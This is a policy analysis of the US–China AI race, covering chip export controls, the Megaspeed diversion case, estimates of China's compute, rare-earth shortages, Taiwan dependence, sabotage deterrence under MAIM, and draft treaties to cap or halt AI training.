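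The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), by an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the act would ban exports to China of every immersion machine ASML makes. An earlier draft would also have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened this to require American permission. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing could have reduced China's existing production as well as slowed its growth.

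A third bill, the Chip Security Act, would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. All three bills were in the House's final version of the annual defense bill on 9 December, but none was law yet. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Congress was expected to pass the defense bill within days. Nvidia, with the White House's support, helped get a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the previous year's defense bill. The company has since lost much of its influence in Congress because of its dealings with a customer in Singapore.

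### Megaspeed

The customer is Megaspeed International, which rented out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. McGuire describes how it grew, drawing largely on New York Times reporting.

In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to Chinese companies abroad. Three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, transferred Megaspeed to a newly created Singaporean company. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets.

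Alibaba then committed to becoming Megaspeed's main customer, and lenders provided billions of dollars. Megaspeed spent billions on AI chips, which suppliers shipped without a license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source is Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The U.S. government has blacklisted Inspur, but companies could still sell chips to Aivres without a license because it is in the United States. According to The Information, Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang allegedly enabled more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China.

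Three different things may have happened to these chips. If Megaspeed was really a Singaporean company and Alibaba rented chips that stayed in Malaysia, the arrangement was probably legal until November 2026. If Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese company, as U.S. officials suspect, the sales needed licenses even if no chips reached China. If someone moved the chips to China, that was smuggling. Alibaba would get about the same computing power in the first two cases, which is why the new rule covers the user of the chips as well as the buyer.

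A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to The Business Times.

Export controls slow China's AI progress less if Chinese companies can get restricted chips through intermediaries. U.S. officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips, helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia has said it found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

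Huang was the only witness listed for the Senate Banking Committee's 3 December hearing, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*. He testified that he had probably learned around 2025 that people might be smuggling some Nvidia chips into China. He said he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia couldn't be responsible for where its customers sold them. According to McGuire, Huang answered evasively when senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings.

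McGuire calls the affair at least a massive compliance failure. Even if Huang's account is right, the case shows that a license rule based on the buyer's registered address can do little. A new company with $5.7 million in the bank and billions of dollars in orders should have raised questions, but everyone in a position to ask stood to profit from the sale. Nvidia has since said it will require cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its chips for government audits.

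### How much compute does China have?

Chinese developers get compute by importing chips legally, smuggling them, renting them abroad or buying domestic ones. The public figures for these sources are in different units and vary widely in quality.

| Source of compute | Public figure | Reported by | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | $2.4 billion of less advanced Nvidia chips in the latest quarter | Faisal | Which chips these were |
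| Smuggled chips | More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China | Nanos and colleagues | Much of the data is private |
| Rented abroad | $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule | AIAIAI.FYI | Length of the contracts |
| Domestic chips | About 600,000 Huawei 910C chips planned for 2026 | Bloomberg, September 2025 | Whether Huawei met the plan |

The smuggling estimate starts from a mismatch in trade statistics. China's records show 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan's records show going to China. Taiwan records where a server is sent, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The mismatch alone could reflect legal trade, since the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers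 coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is about the price of a server full of AI chips and far more than that of an ordinary one.

Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that comes to about 220,000 chips. Their total of 1.5 gigawatts implies far more. It would run about 1.1 million H100s at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server and cooling. It would also run 750,000 Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each, with as much processing power as 1.7 million H100s. The public trade data therefore supports only a fraction of the total. The rest presumably arrived in earlier years or by other routes, and the firm believes the largest of these is re-export from the United States. Only paying subscribers can see more of the evidence.

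The figure for rented capacity is harder to interpret because the number of chips it represents depends on how long they are rented. At $2 an hour per chip, $12.58 billion would rent about 720,000 H100s for one year or 140,000 for five years. The figure also covers only the business that the rule has disrupted so far.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world had AI chips equivalent to over 15 million H100s, a stock that was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would now be about 45 million, and the smuggled chips would be 2% to 4% of the world's AI compute. Huawei's planned output for 2026 would add about 1%, counting each 910C as roughly four-fifths of an H100 in processing power.

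Counting earlier Huawei chips, other Chinese brands, older legal imports and rented capacity would raise China's share, perhaps to between 5% and 10%. *AI 2027* assumed about 12% for mid-2026, which may be slightly high but isn't clearly wrong. American companies own most of the rest. In Epoch's 2025 sample of large AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the performance and China 15%, but the sample covered no more than a fifth of the world's total.

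If these estimates are roughly right, smugglers have brought in more computing power than Huawei planned to make in 2026. Enforcing the existing rules properly could therefore matter as much as any new restriction on what Nvidia may sell.

### Do controls preserve the lead or build up Huawei?

Supporters of controls argue that compute is the input where the United States has its largest advantage, and that selling it to the main competitor would be foolish. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued for looser rules. He thinks China will have AI chips either way, and that a ban only changes who makes them. In his view, a ban gives Huawei customers, income and engineers who learn to program its chips instead of Nvidia's, and Huawei can eventually sell those chips to the rest of the world. He says Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips fell from 95% to zero.

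Production figures so far support the case for export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if Huawei tripled that number in 2026, its output would be small next to Nvidia's. McGuire estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's output for the year had about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and that this would fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output is growing, but Nvidia sells more chips each year and is improving them faster.

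Huawei announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950, due in 2026, would do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is half as many as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and less than a quarter as many as its B200. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of the 910C chips and outperforms a 72-chip Blackwell rack, but uses about four times as much electricity. China has enough electricity for this, but it can't easily make five times as many chips because it lacks the chipmaking machines and the memory.

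Huang's argument is much stronger against controls on chips than against controls on machines. Banning Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, while banning ASML's machines limits how much of that demand Huawei can meet. A government that wanted to avoid building up Huawei could sell China more chips and fewer machines. For several years the United States and its allies came closer to doing the opposite, and ASML still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The MATCH Act would tighten the controls on machines, but it would also give Chinese toolmakers a larger protected market.

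Chinese developers' statements also suggest the shortage is real. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek admitted that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because the company had used less compute to train it. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. The developers have little reason to exaggerate the shortage, since such remarks encourage Washington to keep the controls.

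Domestic chips haven't been an easy substitute either. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips in 2025, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia for training, keeping Huawei's chips for running the model. The smuggling is also evidence that Huawei sells nothing as good as Nvidia's Blackwell servers, since people pay a premium and risk prison to get them.

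The H200 is the best available test of what happens when Washington relaxes export controls, and the result matched neither side's expectations. Supporters of controls had feared that China would get large numbers of chips, but in February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the U.S. government had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, that it had earned nothing from them yet, and that it didn't know whether China would let the chips in. By December, according to Faisal, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, which presumably refers to revenue from advanced chips.

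The smuggling and Chinese companies' own complaints strongly suggest that they still need American chips. Beijing is probably holding them back from buying to protect Huawei's market, as it did in 2025 when it discouraged them from buying the H20. Companies that could rent or smuggle Blackwell chips also had less reason to want the H200, an older chip that came with a large payment to the U.S. government. If the November rule closes those routes, H200 orders may rise, and Beijing will have to decide how much AI progress to give up to protect Huawei.

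This weakens Huang's case, because selling chips can't win back a market that the Chinese government keeps closed. He could reply that Beijing closed it only because the controls had shown that American supply was unreliable. This has some merit, but China set out to make its own chips well before 2022, and started a large state fund for the industry in 2014. The controls probably made that effort more urgent and gave Huawei customers who were eager to buy its chips.

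Chip scarcity makes efficiency more valuable to Chinese laboratories, but it doesn't give them a lasting advantage in efficiency. Critics who object that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient usually cite DeepSeek, whose engineers found ways to work around the H800's slow connections. But DeepSeek published most of its methods, so American laboratories could apply them to many more chips.

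Export controls have not stopped China from following the U.S. closely. Up to mid-2026, after more than three years of restrictions, its public models were only four to eight months behind American ones. This is partly because the restrictions were weak for much of that time. Chinese companies could buy H800s until late 2023 and rent almost any chip until the remote access rule of November 2026. Distillation also saved them compute. The American lead seems to have grown in the autumn of 2026, but the remote access rule is too recent to have caused that.

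A chip shortage may hurt Chinese companies more from now on, because AI agents and automated research take far more compute than answering questions. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, but it couldn't run a large automated research program on so few. The controls would then slow China most when forecasts such as *AI 2027* predict the fastest progress.

Export controls have little effect on when American companies reach a given capability. These companies may get there slightly sooner, since they can buy some of the scarce chips that China doesn't get. The controls could delay them only indirectly, for example if China retaliated by withholding materials that chipmakers need.

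## How could China slow American AI directly?

China could slow American AI most by cutting Taiwan off from its customers, because Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips. China could also withhold minerals that chipmakers need, which it has already done with little visible effect on AI. It could sabotage American laboratories and data centers, though it isn't publicly known to have tried. Theft and distillation mainly help China catch up, but these measures could delay the date at which anyone reaches a given capability, because they would slow the leader.

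### Minerals that chipmakers need

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). AI chips contain very little of them, but the factories that make the chips depend on them. To cut circuits into a silicon wafer, an etching machine fills a chamber with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma also eats into the machine, and the particles that come loose can ruin the chips. Toolmakers therefore coat the exposed parts with compounds of yttrium, a rare earth (王, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, 2026). The coatings wear out, so even a factory that buys no new machines needs yttrium.

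Other controlled minerals matter more to the equipment around the chips.

| Mineral | Use in AI hardware or chipmaking | Chinese rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | Coatings inside etching machines | License required since April 2025 |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Strong magnets in precision motors | License required since April 2025 |
| Gallium, germanium | Optical links between chips, power electronics | Ban on sales to the United States suspended until 27 January 2027 |
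| Erbium and four other rare earths | Lasers and amplifiers for long-distance fiber | Controls suspended until 10 January 2027 |

In December 2024 China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require a license for exports of seven rare earths, including yttrium. In October 2025 it added five more and claimed authority over goods made abroad, as the United States does with chips. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the product's value. Officials were to decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

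That last set of rules was the most direct threat to American AI, and China has never enforced it. China paused the October measures for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that autumn. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry extended the pause by two months on 9 November 2026, a day before it ran out. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, though it still forbids sales to American military users.

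The truce doesn't cover the April 2025 licenses, so China still controls exports of the mineral that chip factories probably need most. On 6 November, American officials told China's chief trade negotiator that China had to deliver the rare earths it had promised, and he complained about recent American trade restrictions (AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two weeks later but reached no new agreement on the subject, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

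### The yttrium shortage and its substitutes

The April license requirements have caused a severe shortage. 王 reports that China exported 887 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2025 and only 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. It sent about 60 tonnes to the United States in March 2026 and none in May or June. By November a tonne cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China. Some Chinese suppliers who have licenses still won't ship because they fear a buyer will pass the material to someone on a restricted list.

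In February, two North American coating companies told Reuters that they had stopped part of their production. According to Stenlund's *Japan är nära att få slut på viktig metall* (2026), the Financial Times reported in October that Japan could run out of the metal within months and had asked Washington to press China. Japan's industry minister denied that supplies were about to run out, but outsiders can't check because Japan keeps the size of its metal reserves secret.

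So far the shortage has not visibly affected chip production. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in November that its output was unaffected. Nine months after the April controls began, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips was doubling every seven months. A shortage takes a long time to reach the big manufacturers because they keep inventories and there are several companies between them and the yttrium traders.

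Chipmakers can also outbid almost everyone else for yttrium. Yttrium oxide costs $1,150 a kilogram, so the price of one AI chip, around $30,000, would buy 26 kilograms, and the coatings are thin. As long as some yttrium is for sale, makers of ceramics and phosphors will probably go without before chip factories do. But outbidding others won't help if there is none left to buy, and jet engines need yttrium too.

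New suppliers will take a year or more to make much difference. 王 lists several:

- The Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028.
- The French company Solvay has a contract for ore from Brazil, with the first shipments due in 2028.
- USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado on 9 November, but customers are still testing it.

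Investors hesitate to fund new supply because China could end the shortage at any time and ruin them. When USA Rare Earth signed a 15-year sales contract for its Brazilian project, the buyer guaranteed minimum prices for four rare earths but not for yttrium. Developing new supply can also be slow. The Japanese trading house Sojitz began working with Lynas in 2011 and received its first dysprosium and terbium from Malaysia in October 2025.

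Foreign toolmakers could get around the shortage more quickly by buying coating powder from Chinese companies instead of Japanese ones, but this would leave foreign factories just as dependent on China. The license rule covers the raw oxide but exempts some finished products, including certain coating powders. A toolmaker would first have to test the powder and approve the supplier.

If China stopped all sales in January 2027, chip factories would have to rely on stockpiles, recycling and small new suppliers until about 2028. That could reduce output, and it would hurt Japanese and Korean companies as well as American ones. But high prices also fund new mines, and China can use the threat only until its customers have other suppliers. Continued pressure through licenses seems more likely than a complete cutoff, and that pressure has had little effect on American AI in the 20 months since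 it began.

### What depends on Taiwan

TSMC makes the main AI processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so it probably makes more than 90% of the advanced AI chips that American companies use. Most of its leading factories are in Taiwan. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in a 2021 study that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors. That share has since fallen slightly, mainly because of TSMC's plants in Arizona.

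TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production in late 2024, using the process that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need. Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made there in October 2025. TSMC originally planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 60 pieces of silicon of the size Nvidia uses, and each Blackwell chip needs two. A factory of that size could therefore supply about 600,000 chips a month if it made nothing else and every piece worked. Actual output would be lower, because the factory also has to serve Apple and AMD and many pieces have defects, but it would still be useful.

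An AI processor is useless until a packaging plant has joined it to its high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does nearly all of this work in Taiwan. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits to build its first packaging plant in Arizona. The packaging company Amkor expects to open one nearby in early 2028. On those plans, wafers made in Arizona in late 2026 will still have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging. Intel packages its own advanced chips in New Mexico, but Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to use that plant.

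The Arizona factory is also a generation behind. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need a finer process, which TSMC planned to introduce in Arizona in 2027. If Taiwan were cut off today, the United States could make wafers for last year's chips but would struggle to turn those wafers into finished chips.

### A blockade or a war

China could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging any factories. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, its main fuel for generating electricity. A blockade that turned back gas tankers could force the government to ration power. Chip factories also need foreign chemicals, spare parts and visiting engineers. A milder version, in which Chinese coast guard ships inspect some of the traffic, might only raise insurance costs and delay deliveries.

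An invasion would do much more lasting harm, because it could destroy the factories or scatter the people who run them. It probably wouldn't give China a working TSMC. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced machines if China invaded.

Published estimates of the loss mostly cover the whole economy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output, and a blockade about half as much. In the war scenario, China would lose nearly 17% of its output and the United States nearly 7%. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting wider effects such as sanctions. The most useful figure for AI comes from the 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the industry association, which estimated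 that if the world lost Taiwan's chip factories for good, replacing them would take at least three years and $350 billion.

American laboratories would keep the chips they already have, which sit in data centers thousands of miles from Taiwan and need only electricity, cooling and repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days. Even if none of those faulty chips could have been repaired, Meta would have lost only about 6% of the total a year at that rate. Customers could still use Claude and ChatGPT, and researchers could still train models about as large as today's.

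The growth in compute would stop, though, and the forecasts depend on that growth. A stock of compute that doubles every seven months is 3.3 times as large after a year. If deliveries ended, a laboratory that had planned on that growth would have 30% of the compute it expected after one year and 9% after two. It could move some chips from serving customers to research, but this would be a one-time gain and would reduce revenue. Better algorithms would make up part of the shortfall, depending on the timing. If AI systems were already doing most of the research when the blockade began, they might find enough improvements to keep making progress on the existing chips.

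A cutoff would slow Chinese laboratories too, because the Nvidia chips they import, rent and smuggle also come from Taiwan. They would still have Huawei, whose chips now come from factories on the mainland. Suppose American companies hold chips equal to 30 million H100s and Chinese companies 4 million, which fits rough estimates of China's share. Huawei's planned output for 2026 equals about half a million H100s. If Chinese production doubled every year and American companies received no new chips, China would overtake them in the fifth year. By then, new factories elsewhere would probably have replaced much of Taiwan's output. A blockade would therefore badly delay American AI without quickly giving China more compute than the United States.

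Blockading Taiwan to win an AI race would do China serious harm, partly because China also depends on TSMC. Chinese leaders have other reasons to want Taiwan, and those will probably decide whether they act, but chips also affect the decision. If China depended less on TSMC and believed that American AI was about to become decisive, a blockade would harm it less and might achieve more.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

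Sabotage would take fewer resources than a war over Taiwan and would target the laboratories more directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that countries will resort to sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. A country that had it alone might develop weapons that made everyone else's nuclear forces useless, and no promise to use it peacefully would reassure the others, so they would disable the project first. If every country can do this to every other, none can expect to win by racing ahead. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side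 would start a nuclear war that would destroy both.

The paper describes increasingly serious steps a country could take against a rival's AI program. It might begin by spying, then have an insider secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack data centers or their power plants, first with malware and finally with missiles. The strike would come before the rival has the dangerous AI, whereas a nuclear deterrent threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

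None of this applies if the leader's advantage stays small. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal the best model anyway. A commenter on their article, apparently one of the paper's authors, accepts that a small gap gives countries less reason to attack, but adds that faster progress could widen it. The commenter also counts stealing weights as a kind of sabotage, because it too shrinks the gap. China would presumably prefer theft while it remains easy.

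### Can China see the project?

To stop an American AI project in time, China has to know how far along it is. Satellites can count data centers, but a data center's size is weak evidence of how good the algorithms inside are. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials even though China was an obvious target for American intelligence. Arnold writes that a country could miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake an ordinary cloud computing project for a superintelligence project and attack it needlessly.

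He also worries that fear of missing a breakthrough would lead each side to attack early. If American officials thought China was about to sabotage them because it believed they were close to a breakthrough, they would have a reason to strike first. Spying could make matters worse, because a spy sent to measure progress can also steal methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They suggest watching for what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. This would be fairly conspicuous. The critic David Abecassis thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the first superhuman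 programmer and superintelligence.

Nine months would give China enough time to act if it knew when they had started. It might well know, because American laboratories guard their secrets poorly. But AI's share of research is rising gradually, so there may be no clear day on which recursive self-improvement begins. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem because each step is too small to justify an attack.

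If a laboratory reached RAND's highest level of security against theft, China would also learn much less about its progress and would have to guess. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to share some information deliberately and to avoid defenses against sabotage that look like preparation for a bid for power. In theory, a company can protect its weights and still let inspectors see how it uses its chips, but no rival powers have tried this yet.

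### Can China disable it?

There is a fairly strong case that sabotage would work against a single site. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax. China also has the hackers to attempt it. Taiwan's security bureau counted 2.63 million attempts a day to break into government networks in 2025, though *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) classes China's campaign there as espionage even when the hackers shut nothing down. American agencies warned in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had hidden inside American infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis.

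In 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones attacked American data centers in the Gulf. More than six months later, Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost data permanently. These were ordinary cloud facilities within range of cheap drones, and most American AI data centers are much farther from any enemy. But the attacks show that repairs can take more than half a year, even for a company as rich as Amazon.

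Stopping a whole project is harder than damaging a building. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a company could rebuild or move its training elsewhere, and that methods for training across several sites are improving. Suppose an attacker disabled 70% of a laboratory's chips. If the laboratory's stock had been doubling every seven months, the remaining 30% would be about what it had a year earlier, when it was already training frontier models. Its researchers would still know what they had learned since. China would also have to do this to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at about the same time, because any one of them could continue if the others stopped.

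The most famous case of industrial sabotage had a similarly limited effect. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's about 9,000 uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

Covert sabotage might do more damage for the effort involved. An intruder who subtly corrupted training data or software could waste weeks of work. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons often enough that the engineers might blame their own code. No such attack on a frontier laboratory is publicly known, but a successful one might be mistaken for an ordinary failure.

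The threat of sabotage alone could also slow research, which is part of what Hendrycks and Khoja intend. A company that expected sabotage would have to keep spare equipment, check its suppliers and guard more sites, which would take money and staff away from research. The United Arab Emirates is already considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rather make American AI resilient enough to survive an attack, which would make sabotage less tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably see some of these measures as provocative.

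### Can it avoid a war?

This is the weakest premise. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who feared American superintelligence might still consider a nuclear war worse. American officials who expected this could ignore the threat of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat to support their own side. Critics had complained that nobody has defined which AI projects would trigger sabotage, and they reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. This is a good answer to the complaint about vague limits, but it also suggests that American deterrence works. A Chinese attack on data centers or their power supply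 is the kind that American deterrence is meant to prevent.

They have a better reply to Wildeford and Delaney's objection that the victim may not know who attacked. Nuclear deterrence would fail in that case, because the victim couldn't retaliate against the right country. MAIM only requires that the project stop working, and an anonymous attacker is less likely to start a war. This favors covert sabotage, which is also the kind of attack least likely to stop a project completely.

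Nearly everyone today regards training an AI model as a legitimate business and bombing a data center as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change too once governments understand what superintelligence would mean, and they regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression. They may be right about how governments' views would change, but the comparison with Iran has become less reassuring since 2025, because the 2026 strikes led to a war in which data centers were among the first targets. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do.

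*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, proposes restraint on both sides as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja also want negotiated inspections eventually, but think governments will accept them only under the pressure of possible sabotage.

The evidence makes small, deniable acts of sabotage much more plausible than an open campaign to destroy American AI. Such acts could still add up if both countries kept committing them. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent in one of the endings, but Chinese sabotage never does OpenBrain much harm. One of the scenario's authors later called sabotage somewhat underexplored in it. The authors had assumed that the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out, but were quite unsure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. If attackers did, he thought, both countries could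 slow down a lot, in which case the United States might keep its lead but superintelligence would arrive later than in the story.

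## What would an agreement to slow AI contain, and could it be verified?

The United States and China could agree to slow down together instead of sabotaging each other's laboratories. The mildest agreements would only require them to exchange warnings, and the strictest would require them to stop work toward superintelligence for decades. Each government could probably check what happens in the other's large, declared data centers if it had inspectors on site. Hidden clusters and new algorithms are much harder to check, and no treaty could force either country to stay in it.

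### Five kinds of agreement

An agreement to report incidents would slow progress least. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), outlines one adapted from an existing forum in which the two countries' armed forces discuss dangerous encounters at sea. Officials, companies and cybersecurity staff would consult after an accident and review what went wrong. A laboratory might slow down after a frightening report, but the agreement would not require it to.

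The two countries could also share testing standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that they exchange methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Exchanging methods would take almost no time away from research. Requiring every model to pass the tests before release would delay releases, though companies could still use untested models internally.

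Limits on particular uses of AI mostly change what it is used for rather than slow its development. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, proposes talks on military AI that would build on a November 2024 agreement about nuclear command. Other proposals would have the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Such promises are hard to verify because the same model can write both ordinary software and cyberattacks.

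A cap on training compute would slow progress directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft such a cap, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Later proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four with strict limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest would have forbidden GPT-4, and the highest would allow a training run almost 50 times as large as GPT-4's.

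A cap can also be conditional. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) suggests a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Progress would continue at full speed until a warning sign appeared, but the governments would need working verification by then.

A halt goes furthest, because it combines a low cap with a ban on research that would make the cap useless.

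### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the most detailed draft of a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. The draft treats the United States and China as founding members and sets these limits:

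| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, permission from U.S. and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The draft would forbid even a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It sets a low limit because nobody can predict how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. People could still use existing models such as ChatGPT, and the treaty's technical staff could exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

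The rules for chips would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters and put them in declared facilities under international monitoring. Smaller clusters would be exempt because they are slow. At half their top speed, 16 H100s need a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Monitors would also follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data center, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

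The research ban covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers better AI chips and ways of training a model across many small sites. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

Either country could request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, a council of the two governments would first have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes against it. A veto would look suspicious, but the draft would be stronger if it adopted the convention's voting rule.

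A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. Penalties would start with extra monitoring and sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or airstrikes on data centers. A country that attacked would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression. The agreement would turn much of the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe into law. Its advantage over that standoff is that each side could look inside the other's data centers before deciding whether to attack.

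MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes governments adopting these measures in stages. The two countries would begin with joint promises and domestic tracking of chips. They would then warn each other of major training runs and test verification methods together, and only later accept binding limits.

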